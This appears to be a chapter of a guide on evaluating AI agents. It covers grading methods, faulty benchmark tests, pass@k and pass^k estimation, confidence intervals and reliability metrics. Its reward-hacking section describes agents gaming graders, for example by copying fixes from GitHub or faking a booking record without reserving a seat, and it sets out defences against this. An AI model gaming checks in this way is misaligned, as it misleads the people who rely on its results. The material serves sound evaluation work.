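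Cognition replaced its programming test within months. The new version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), takes tasks from 55% more projects than its predecessor and grades them more strictly. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10.4 points on version 1.1 (54.6% to 44.2%) and by 27.8 points on version 2.0 (45.5% to 17.7%). Version 2.0 separates the models better, and both scored lower on it because the test is harder.

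A saturated test can still be useful. The airline wants its agent to complete nearly every request, and if the score drops after a software update, it will know that something broke. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems with web access, so the test can barely measure further improvement, but it can still measure large improvements over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 27.

### Ways of scoring a run

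| Method | How it could grade a ticket change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | A program runs prepared checks on the agent's work, such as whether it calculated the right fee | Faults that nobody wrote a check for, and correct work in an unexpected form |
| Check of the final state | A program compares the reservation in the database with the correct one | False statements to the customer, and damage to other records |
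| Rubric applied by a model | A model answers a list of questions, such as whether the email explains the fee | Mistakes that the grading model would make too |
| Expert judgement | An experienced clerk reads the whole exchange | Small errors when the clerk is tired, and differences between one clerk and another |
| Partial credit | The agent earns points for milestones, such as finding the reservation and calculating the fee | Whether the customer can actually fly on Thursday |

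These methods work best together. The airline could have a program check the database, a model read the emails, and a clerk review a sample of both.

Automatic checks need answers in a form that a program can recognise, which isn't always the form people would use. Physicists often write results as formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. Chandra and colleagues considered having a model compare the formulas but decided that this would introduce another source of error. Instead, they gave the agents numerical values to put into the formulas, so that a program could check the resulting numbers. This makes grading more dependable, but a correct number doesn't prove that the agent's argument was valid, a limitation that also concerns *PHYRD*.

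Rubrics can cover qualities that automatic tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues gave agents 70 tasks in *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Each model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks if judged by automatic tests alone, but its pass rate on the rubric's compulsory items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because the agent had left duplicate or obsolete code behind. Three experts reviewed the rubrics beforehand, and the team removed any item that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

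Partial credit helps show progress on long tasks, where the success rate may stay at zero for years. But an agent that completes six of seven milestones and then books the wrong day has done nothing useful for the customer. Milestone scoring can also penalise an agent that takes a valid shortcut. It is safer to report milestones separately and count only finished tasks as successes.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

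FrontierCode combines several of these methods. Its tasks come from *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into *blockers*, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser matters such as style. A run that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of all the criteria that it meets, weighted by criterion.

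Programs check whether the agent's code change works and affects only the necessary files, while a model judges readability. When the agent has to write its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If a valid solution uses unexpected names, a model can adapt the reference tests to match them.

One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of longer warnings through the function and sent the remaining lines directly to the same output. Users would see identical text, but the change failed a blocker because a future edit to the function might affect only the first line. Failing the change is reasonable if the claim is about code that other people will maintain, but it should pass if the claim is only that the program works.

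Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers. Many of them concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt didn't mention. Cognition reported 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November. These figures are average scores, not success rates. A change that passes every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of mergeable changes is at least as high as the score and may be much higher.

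### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each task to remove faulty ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

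They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, would run only if the agent had created a function with a particular name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it had picked because they were difficult for a model. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more faults. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the test "Flawed". If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which is close to what the best models had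 already reached.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

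The best score on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. A model may also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

### Wrong answers in the key

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers on TheoPhysEval wrong. When they checked with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' reference solutions. In each of these cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

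The remaining failure is also open to question, because the intended solution depended on a loose reading of the prompt. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no agent solved it. A later check found two prompts that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the team widened the answer key to accept the choices the agents had made.

Investigating only the disagreements between an agent and an expert has the same bias as METR's search for faulty tasks, which covered only failed runs. If the agent and the expert make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody checks them. A random sample of the answers marked correct is worth checking too. For TheoPhysEval, this would probably not change the general finding, because an agent is unlikely to match many of the expert's wrong answers when they are hard to guess.

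### Automatic scores and usable work

METR has twice compared automatic scores with people's judgement of the same code. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged none of them ready to merge.

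All four changes that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a change acceptable. The tasks had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work might still have saved time. These estimates are rough, and the two projects have unusually strict standards.

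The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR told them to ignore missing tests because it hadn't asked the models to write any. METR counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejected. When maintainers checked failed changes for 27 tasks, they found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

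The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good change from a model as a good one from a person, which is plausible but hard to verify.

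METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap shrank from 35 points to 24, so some of the rejected changes were near misses. But the human changes also did better by this standard, with about 85% passing, and the adjusted results stayed much the same.

About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. By this finding, if an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, an evaluator should expect its changes to be usable without revision on only about 30%. This gap isn't a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt, while human authors usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the gap may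 have changed since.

### Checking a grader against people

An evaluator can estimate how often a grader is wrong by taking a random sample of the runs it passed and another of the runs it failed. People who know the work judge each run without seeing the grader's verdict. The evaluator counts false passes and false failures separately, because overall agreement can mislead. If 95% of runs succeed, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time.

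At least two people should judge some of the same runs, to show how much their judgments differ. As METR found with the 47 human changes, experts may reject work that other experts have already accepted. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and marked 249 as broken. In a separate review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. The engineers were also more than twice as likely to report tests that let incomplete work pass.

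Evaluators can look for grader errors before running any agent. Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then write a valid solution that differed from the reference. If the bad solution passed or the valid one failed, the author revised the criteria. Cognition reports that the resulting benchmark has 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere its announcement applies that figure only to false passes.

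### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is passing the grader without doing the task. The airline's agent would be reward hacking if it entered Thursday's flight in the reservation record without reserving a seat. A grader that checks only the record would pass the run. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of such behaviour on its own tasks.

Preventing agents from cheating is simpler than catching them afterwards. In METR's first comparison, some agents found the human author's solution on GitHub, which hosts the code. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by blocking network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the fix. Evaluators can also hide the tests from the agent and check afterwards that it hasn't altered any test files.

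Evaluators still have to review the runs. A program or model can search all of them for warning signs, such as an attempt to open the grader's files or a result that came far too quickly. People then read the suspicious runs and a random sample of the others, because an automatic search may miss a new trick. When METR found agents copying from GitHub, it checked every other run on the same tasks by hand and found a few more cases.

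The reviewer has to separate reward hacking from honest work that passed a weak test. An agent that mistakes a partial bug fix for a complete one hasn't exploited anything, though its run should also count as a failure. Similarly, if the airline never told its agent that a change requires a reserved seat, the shortcut may be a misunderstanding. The run fails either way because the customer has no seat, but the airline would fix a misunderstanding differently from reward hacking.

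### Correcting a score

Suppose the airline reviews all 200 runs that produced its 82% success rate. In 10 of the requests, the customer had two reservations and didn't make clear which one she meant. The agent had nobody to ask, so it had to guess, and it matched the answer key in 2 runs and failed the other 8. The airline removes all 10. It also changes 6 other runs from failures to successes because the agent had booked a flight that met the request just as well as the one in the key. Finally, it marks 20 runs as failures because the agent had changed the record without reserving a seat.

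| Stage | Successes | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 164 | 200 | 82.0% |
| After removing the 10 unclear requests | 162 | 190 | 85.3% |
| After accepting the 6 valid alternatives | 168 | 190 | 88.4% |
| After failing the 20 exploited runs | 148 | 190 | 77.9% |

The airline would have missed the exploited runs and reported a rate close to 90% if it had looked for faults only among the failures. Looking only for exploits would have given a rate of 144 out of 200, or 72%.

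The success rate also depends on how evaluators count exploited runs. Excluding them would give 148 out of 170, or 87%, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the shortcut. That may be reasonable for a researcher, who could close the loophole and run those 20 requests again. For the airline, 77.9% is the better figure. It counts the exploited runs as failures, and the agent the airline tested would have left those 20 customers without a seat.

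## Repeating runs and calculating success rates

The airline's corrected success rate of 77.9% comes from one run per request, so it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same 148 requests right on a second run, or how many of the 42 failures were bad luck. To find out, the airline has to run the agent on each request several times.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Nothing changed between the ten repeats of a setup, yet the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged 23.9% in one setup, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4%. The best of those ten scores is 2.5 points above the average, which is as large as many reported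 improvements.

Runs usually diverge near the start. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both runs were at temperature zero, which only delays the first difference. Temperature zero can also change the score, as it did in one scaffold, where DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the result then applies to a different setup.

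Results on a single task can vary far more from run to run than the total score does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three runs, which suggests a consistent obstacle rather than chance.

### Three measures from the same runs

*pass@1* is the probability that a single run at a task succeeds. To estimate it along with *pass@k* (at least one success in k runs) and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k", successes in all k runs), an evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. For one task:

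- pass@1 = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator then averages each measure over all the tasks.

The formulas count groups of k runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs at a request, and k is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 3/10 and pass@2 is 9/10. In the airline's earlier test, where 32% of runs succeeded, averaging over the ten requests gives a pass@2 of 49% and a pass^2 of 15%.

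Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the estimator above. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Such a gain is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A later version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the problems' own tests to pick a working attempt from 100, but only 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability.

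*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The simulated customer could phrase the same request differently in each run, so pass^8 here also reflects how well the agent coped with changes in wording.

### Two agents with the same average

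Suppose agents A and B both have a success rate of 60%. A always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while B succeeds 60% of the time on every task.

| Measure | Question it answers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does a single run succeed? | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | On a typical task, how likely is at least one success in five runs? | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | On a typical task, how likely are five successes in five runs? | 60% | 7.8% |

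Agent B's pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%, and its pass^5 is 0.6^5, or 7.8%. Repeating a failed run never helps agent A. Retrying each of agent B's failed runs once would raise its share of completed tasks from 60% to 84%, provided someone notices the failure and it did no lasting damage.

pass^5 is easy to misread as the chance of serving five customers in a row. If five customers send unrelated requests, the chance that agent A completes all five is 0.6^5, or 7.8%, the same as for agent B. Agent A's consistency is valuable when the same kinds of request come back, because the staff can learn which ones to keep for themselves.

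*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes this difference with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from some tasks being harder than others. The rest comes from the agent behaving inconsistently on the same task. The intraclass correlation is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B.

### Where real agents fall

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in that last third, its pass^5 would be about 34% and its pass@5 about 66%. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would have a pass^5 of 3% and a pass@5 of 97%.

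"Always" here means in every run METR made, normally six per task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time, so success on some of the tasks in the first group is probably less certain than it looks.

Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern with more runs. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. Evaluators therefore can't calculate pass^k by raising an agent's average success rate to the power k, because differences in difficulty between tasks make the true pass^k higher. These differences also make the true pass@k lower than the average success rate would suggest.

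Raghavendra and colleagues published results for more capable agents in May 2026. They ran each agent three times on the 284 tasks of SWE Atlas, which involve answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 37.4% | 24.3% |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
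| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% |

Scores on pass^3, which requires success in all three runs, were one-half to one-third of those on pass@3, which requires success in at least one. Requiring consistency also changed how some agents compared. For example, Sonnet 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.4 points on pass@1 but by only half a point on pass^3.

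Part of the drop could come from inconsistent grading, since a model judged each rubric item. When the team had a model grade 30 answers five times each, its five judgments agreed on 99.2% of the items. An answer must satisfy every compulsory item to pass, so even rare disagreements could change a few results, but they are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

### Estimating pass^k from few runs

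An estimate of pass^k can be very noisy when n is only slightly larger than k. Suppose the airline runs one request 10 times to estimate pass^8. If the agent's true success rate on that request is 80%, the true pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 17%. The table compares the estimator above with a simpler one, which raises the measured success rate to the eighth power.

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Estimator above | Simple power |
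|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | at most 6% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

When a task is run ten times, the estimated chance that eight runs will all succeed is 2.2% with eight successes, 20% with nine and 100% with ten. Ten runs contain 45 groups of eight, and each run belongs to 36 of them, so a single failure leaves only 9 groups in which every run succeeded.

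The first estimator is nevertheless *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Each group of eight runs is a fair test of whether eight independent runs all succeed, and the estimator averages the results of these tests. Multiplying each of its possible values by its probability in the table and adding the results gives exactly 17%.

The simple power is biased because it is equivalent to drawing eight of the ten results with replacement, so the same run can count more than once. Repeating a successful run adds a guaranteed success, which makes the agent look too consistent. In this example, the simple power averages 29%, compared with the true 17%. For pass@k, the simple formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, errs in the other direction because repeated failures count as separate attempts. Chen and colleagues showed that it consistently underestimates pass@k.

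When the agent succeeds in 8 of the 10 runs, the simple power happens to give the right answer, and the unbiased estimator is far too low. Overall, though, the simple power is only slightly less variable. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far estimates typically fall from their average, is about 29 points, compared with 30 for the unbiased estimator. Averaging over 100 such requests would cut both standard deviations to about 3 points but leave the simple power's 12-point bias unchanged. The airline should therefore use the unbiased estimator and, unless it can make far more than 10 runs of each request, report pass^8 only as an average over many requests.

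Some published results are based on very few runs. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses pass^k in its evaluation, but its customer-support experiment has only 19 conversations across 5 tasks and 4 simulated personalities, or about one for each combination. It reports pass rates of 50% and 100% for different personalities on the same task, a difference that could easily be luck with so little data.

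### Confidence intervals

The usual confidence interval for a success rate is based on the rate's *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured rate and the underlying one. For a rate p measured in n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For the airline's 148 successes in 190 runs, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 72% to 84%.

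This method assumes that the rate's random error follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 20 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as though failure were impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many tests with known success rates to see how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Resampling the data many times, as METR does for time horizons, didn't solve the problem.

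Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. For 20 successes in 20 runs, both give a lower limit of about 84%. The airline's earlier interval of 76% to 87% for 164 successes in 200 runs is also a Wilson interval. A third method, Clopper-Pearson, produces intervals that contain the true success rate at least 95% of the time, but they tend to be wider than necessary.

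### Runs that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent draws from the work that the claim covers. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, because they share its difficulty. If the airline runs 50 requests four times each, it has 200 results, but they cover only 50 requests. Miller's solution is to average the runs for each task, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

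Raghavendra and colleagues instead treated their 852 runs per agent as independent, which gave GPT-5.4 in Codex a margin of plus or minus 3.3 points. The agent's pass@1 and pass^3 scores limit how much its results could have varied between tasks, and imply a margin of roughly 4.5 to 5.2 points if the 284 tasks are a sample of a larger body of work. If the claim covered only those 284 tasks, the margin should be smaller than 3.3 points, because only random variation between runs would matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. The airline needs the wider margin because its customers will send new requests next month.

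Different tasks can also be related. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. *Clustered standard errors* correct for this by measuring how strongly results within a group are correlated. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

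Suppose the airline's 200 requests come from 50 companies, with four requests each, and the agent succeeds on 80%. If the requests were independent, the margin of error would be plus or minus 5.5 points. If results within a company have a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows to 8.8 points. If the four results from each company are always the same, it is 11 points, as it would be for 50 independent requests. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are still too small when the test is small, so an airline with only ten such companies should treat even the corrected margin with caution.

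### More tasks or more runs?

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between new tasks and repeats. Miller considers an agent whose success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Running each task six times reduces it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of tasks still adds uncertainty.

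On the same assumption, the airline could spend 600 runs in these ways:

| Plan | Margin on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 600 requests, 1 run each | ±4.0 points |
| 200 requests, 3 runs each | ±5.2 points |
| 100 requests, 6 runs each | ±6.5 points |

Running each new request once gives the most precise average but provides no information about pass^k. Repeats make more sense when tasks take a long time to write, as with the programming tasks that took maintainers more than 40 hours each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* suggests at least five runs per task. The airline has plenty of mail, so it could run most requests once and a random subset many times.

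At the other extreme, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports running each pairing 52 times on a single programming task. That many repeats can measure a difference on that task precisely, but they can't show whether it would hold on others.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose the airline tests its current agent and a new one on the same 200 requests, running each request once per agent. The current agent succeeds on 156 (78%) and the new one on 166 (83%). If the airline treats these as two separate tests, the 95% interval for the 5-point improvement runs from about −3 to 13 points, so the new agent might be worse.

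A *paired comparison* uses the difference on each request instead. Suppose the new agent succeeded on 14 requests that the current one failed, and failed 4 that the current one completed. They had the same result on the other 182. The interval for the improvement is now about 1 to 9 points. If the agents were equally good, the 18 requests on which they differed would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time.

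Pairing works because many requests are easy for both agents or hard for both. If the split had been 28 to 18, the improvement would still be 5 points, but the paired interval would run from about −2 to 12 points, hardly narrower than the unpaired one. To tell these cases apart, the airline needs the results for each request, which a published table of average scores doesn't contain.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs. Wang calculates the smallest statistically significant difference on HumanEval, the 164 problems from the Codex paper, for typical models that solve about half of them. The difference is 11 points with one run per model and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces it to 8 points on its own, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

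*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good) doesn't make a comparison based on a single run reliable. The warning holds when something affects a whole set of runs at once, such as an overloaded provider on the day the airline tested one of the agents. It is too strong if the runs on different tasks are independent, because the variation in results across tasks already includes the luck in each run.

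Before testing, the airline can use Miller's formula to estimate how many requests it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs about 7.85 × V/d² tasks, where V is the variance of the difference between the two agents' scores on a single task. If the agents differ on 9% of requests, detecting a 3-point improvement takes about 780 requests. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

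Bjarnason and colleagues make a similar calculation for SWE-bench Verified and find that evaluators need about 9 runs of the whole test per agent to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. Wang objects to measuring this kind of noise alone, since a different set of 500 tasks might favour the other agent.

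### How many clean runs support a claim of 99%?

Suppose the airline wants to claim that its agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, and the agent has not failed in any test run. If its true success rate were exactly 99%, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n. For a lower rate, the probability would be smaller still. The airline can make its claim with 95% confidence once that probability is 5% or less:

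0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

It therefore needs 299 successes and no failures. The same calculation gives the number for other rates.

| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

This claim is one-sided, because the airline only needs to rule out rates below 99%. The airline would need 368 clean runs for the lower end of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval to reach 99%.

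A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but the airline would then need 473 runs in total. It must decide before testing how many failures it will allow. If it starts again after every failure and reports only the first unbroken series of 299 successes, even a poor agent will eventually pass.

Each of the 299 runs should use a different request, drawn at random from the work the claim covers. If the airline runs 100 requests three times each and sees no failures, it has 300 clean runs. But if repeats of the same request always give the same result, it has learned no more than it would from 100 runs, which support a claim of only about 97%. The grading also has to be accurate, because missing even one failure among the 299 runs would make the claim unjustified.

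An agent needs a true success rate well above 99% to have a good chance of passing this test. An agent with a true rate of 99% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.9% would do so about 74% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the agent's success rate is below 99%.

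## Measuring reliability apart from average success

Agents with the same success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed, whether they cope with a slow booking system, and what they do when they fail. One may leave a failed request untouched, while another refunds the wrong amount. Measuring their success rates more precisely would not help the airline detect these differences.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for such differences. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet apply to agents, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will face or which conditions it must handle. They instead used four concerns that recur in aviation,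 nuclear power, car manufacturing and similar fields.

| Dimension | Metrics | Engineering practice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Flight-critical software must behave the same way every time, and nuclear safety systems must respond within tight time limits |
| Robustness | Faults, altered interfaces, reworded prompts | Aviation equipment must withstand extreme temperatures and vibration, and a car safety standard covers failures that occur although every part works as designed |
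| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Nuclear risk analysts list the ways a plant can fail and estimate the probability of each |
| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | Aviation rules allow worse failures less often, with a target of under one catastrophe per billion flight hours |

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency

To measure *outcome consistency*, an evaluator runs each task several times, calculates its success rate p, scores the task as (2p − 1)², and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. At a success rate of 90%, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. It is also 0.64 at 10%, because the measure treats consistent failure the same as consistent success.

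In the airline's earlier test of ten requests with five runs each, the one request with five successes and the two with none each score 1. The four with one success each score 0.36, and the three with two or three successes each score 0.04. The average is 0.46, and almost half of that comes from the two requests the agent never completed.

Five runs are too few to measure an erratic agent well. If an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding on every request, its true outcome consistency would be 0, but its measured consistency over five runs would average 0.2, because chance alone would make some requests look consistent.

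An early version of the paper used a formula that scored a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, which would have given the airline's agent 0.30. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its results, explains the correction. Before the correction, *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which isn't comparable with the figures below.

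*Trajectory consistency* compares the actions an agent takes in different runs of a task. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, it covers only successful runs. Suppose the airline's agent changes a ticket correctly twice. In one run it finds the reservation, searches for flights, calculates the fee, asks the customer and changes the record. In the other, it calculates the fee before it searches. The agent took each type of action equally often in both runs, so it scores 1 for types of action. The metric for order counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here, a sequence of five actions needs two edits, so the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

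*Resource consistency* measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs of the same task. If their standard deviations average 30% of their means, the score is e^−0.3, or 0.74. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric is the success rate under some disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If the airline's agent completes 80% of requests in their original wording and 72% after someone rewords them, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. An agent that completes only 20% of requests with either wording scores 1.

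*Fault injection* means making the agent's tools fail on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of tool calls, chosen at random. Three-quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors or messages that the agent had made too many requests. The rest included dropped connections and incomplete data.

But in the published outline of the code, the test software tries up to three times to recover from a fault, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls would therefore leave the agent with a fault to handle. In a run with 20 tool calls, the chance of at least one such fault is about 35%. This is a mild test, and an airline with an unreliable booking system should inject more faults, including cases where the system changes the booking but times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again may then charge the customer twice.

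To test how agents handle altered interfaces, the team changed the format of the information but not its content. For example, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM. An agent that understands what it is reading should cope with these changes, while one that relies on a particular layout may not.

For the prompt test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Evaluators who use this method need to check that each version still describes the same task. One example task in the paper is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one rewording, the user asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps. Rewordings like this make an agent look more robust than it is, while leaving out a necessary detail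 makes it look less robust.

### Predictability

An agent is easier to supervise if its confidence shows which results need checking. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They scored these confidence ratings in three ways.

- *Calibration* measures whether confidence matches the success rate. The evaluator sorts the tasks into ten bands by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band. She averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each band, and subtracts the result from 1.
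- *Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds. The evaluator pairs every successful task with every failed one and counts the share of pairs in which the successful task had the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.
- The *Brier score* combines both. The evaluator takes the difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), squares it and averages over all tasks. The team subtracts this average from 1 so that higher is better.

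Suppose two agents each complete 80 of the airline's 100 requests. Agent C always reports 80% confidence. Agent D reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails.

| Metric | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
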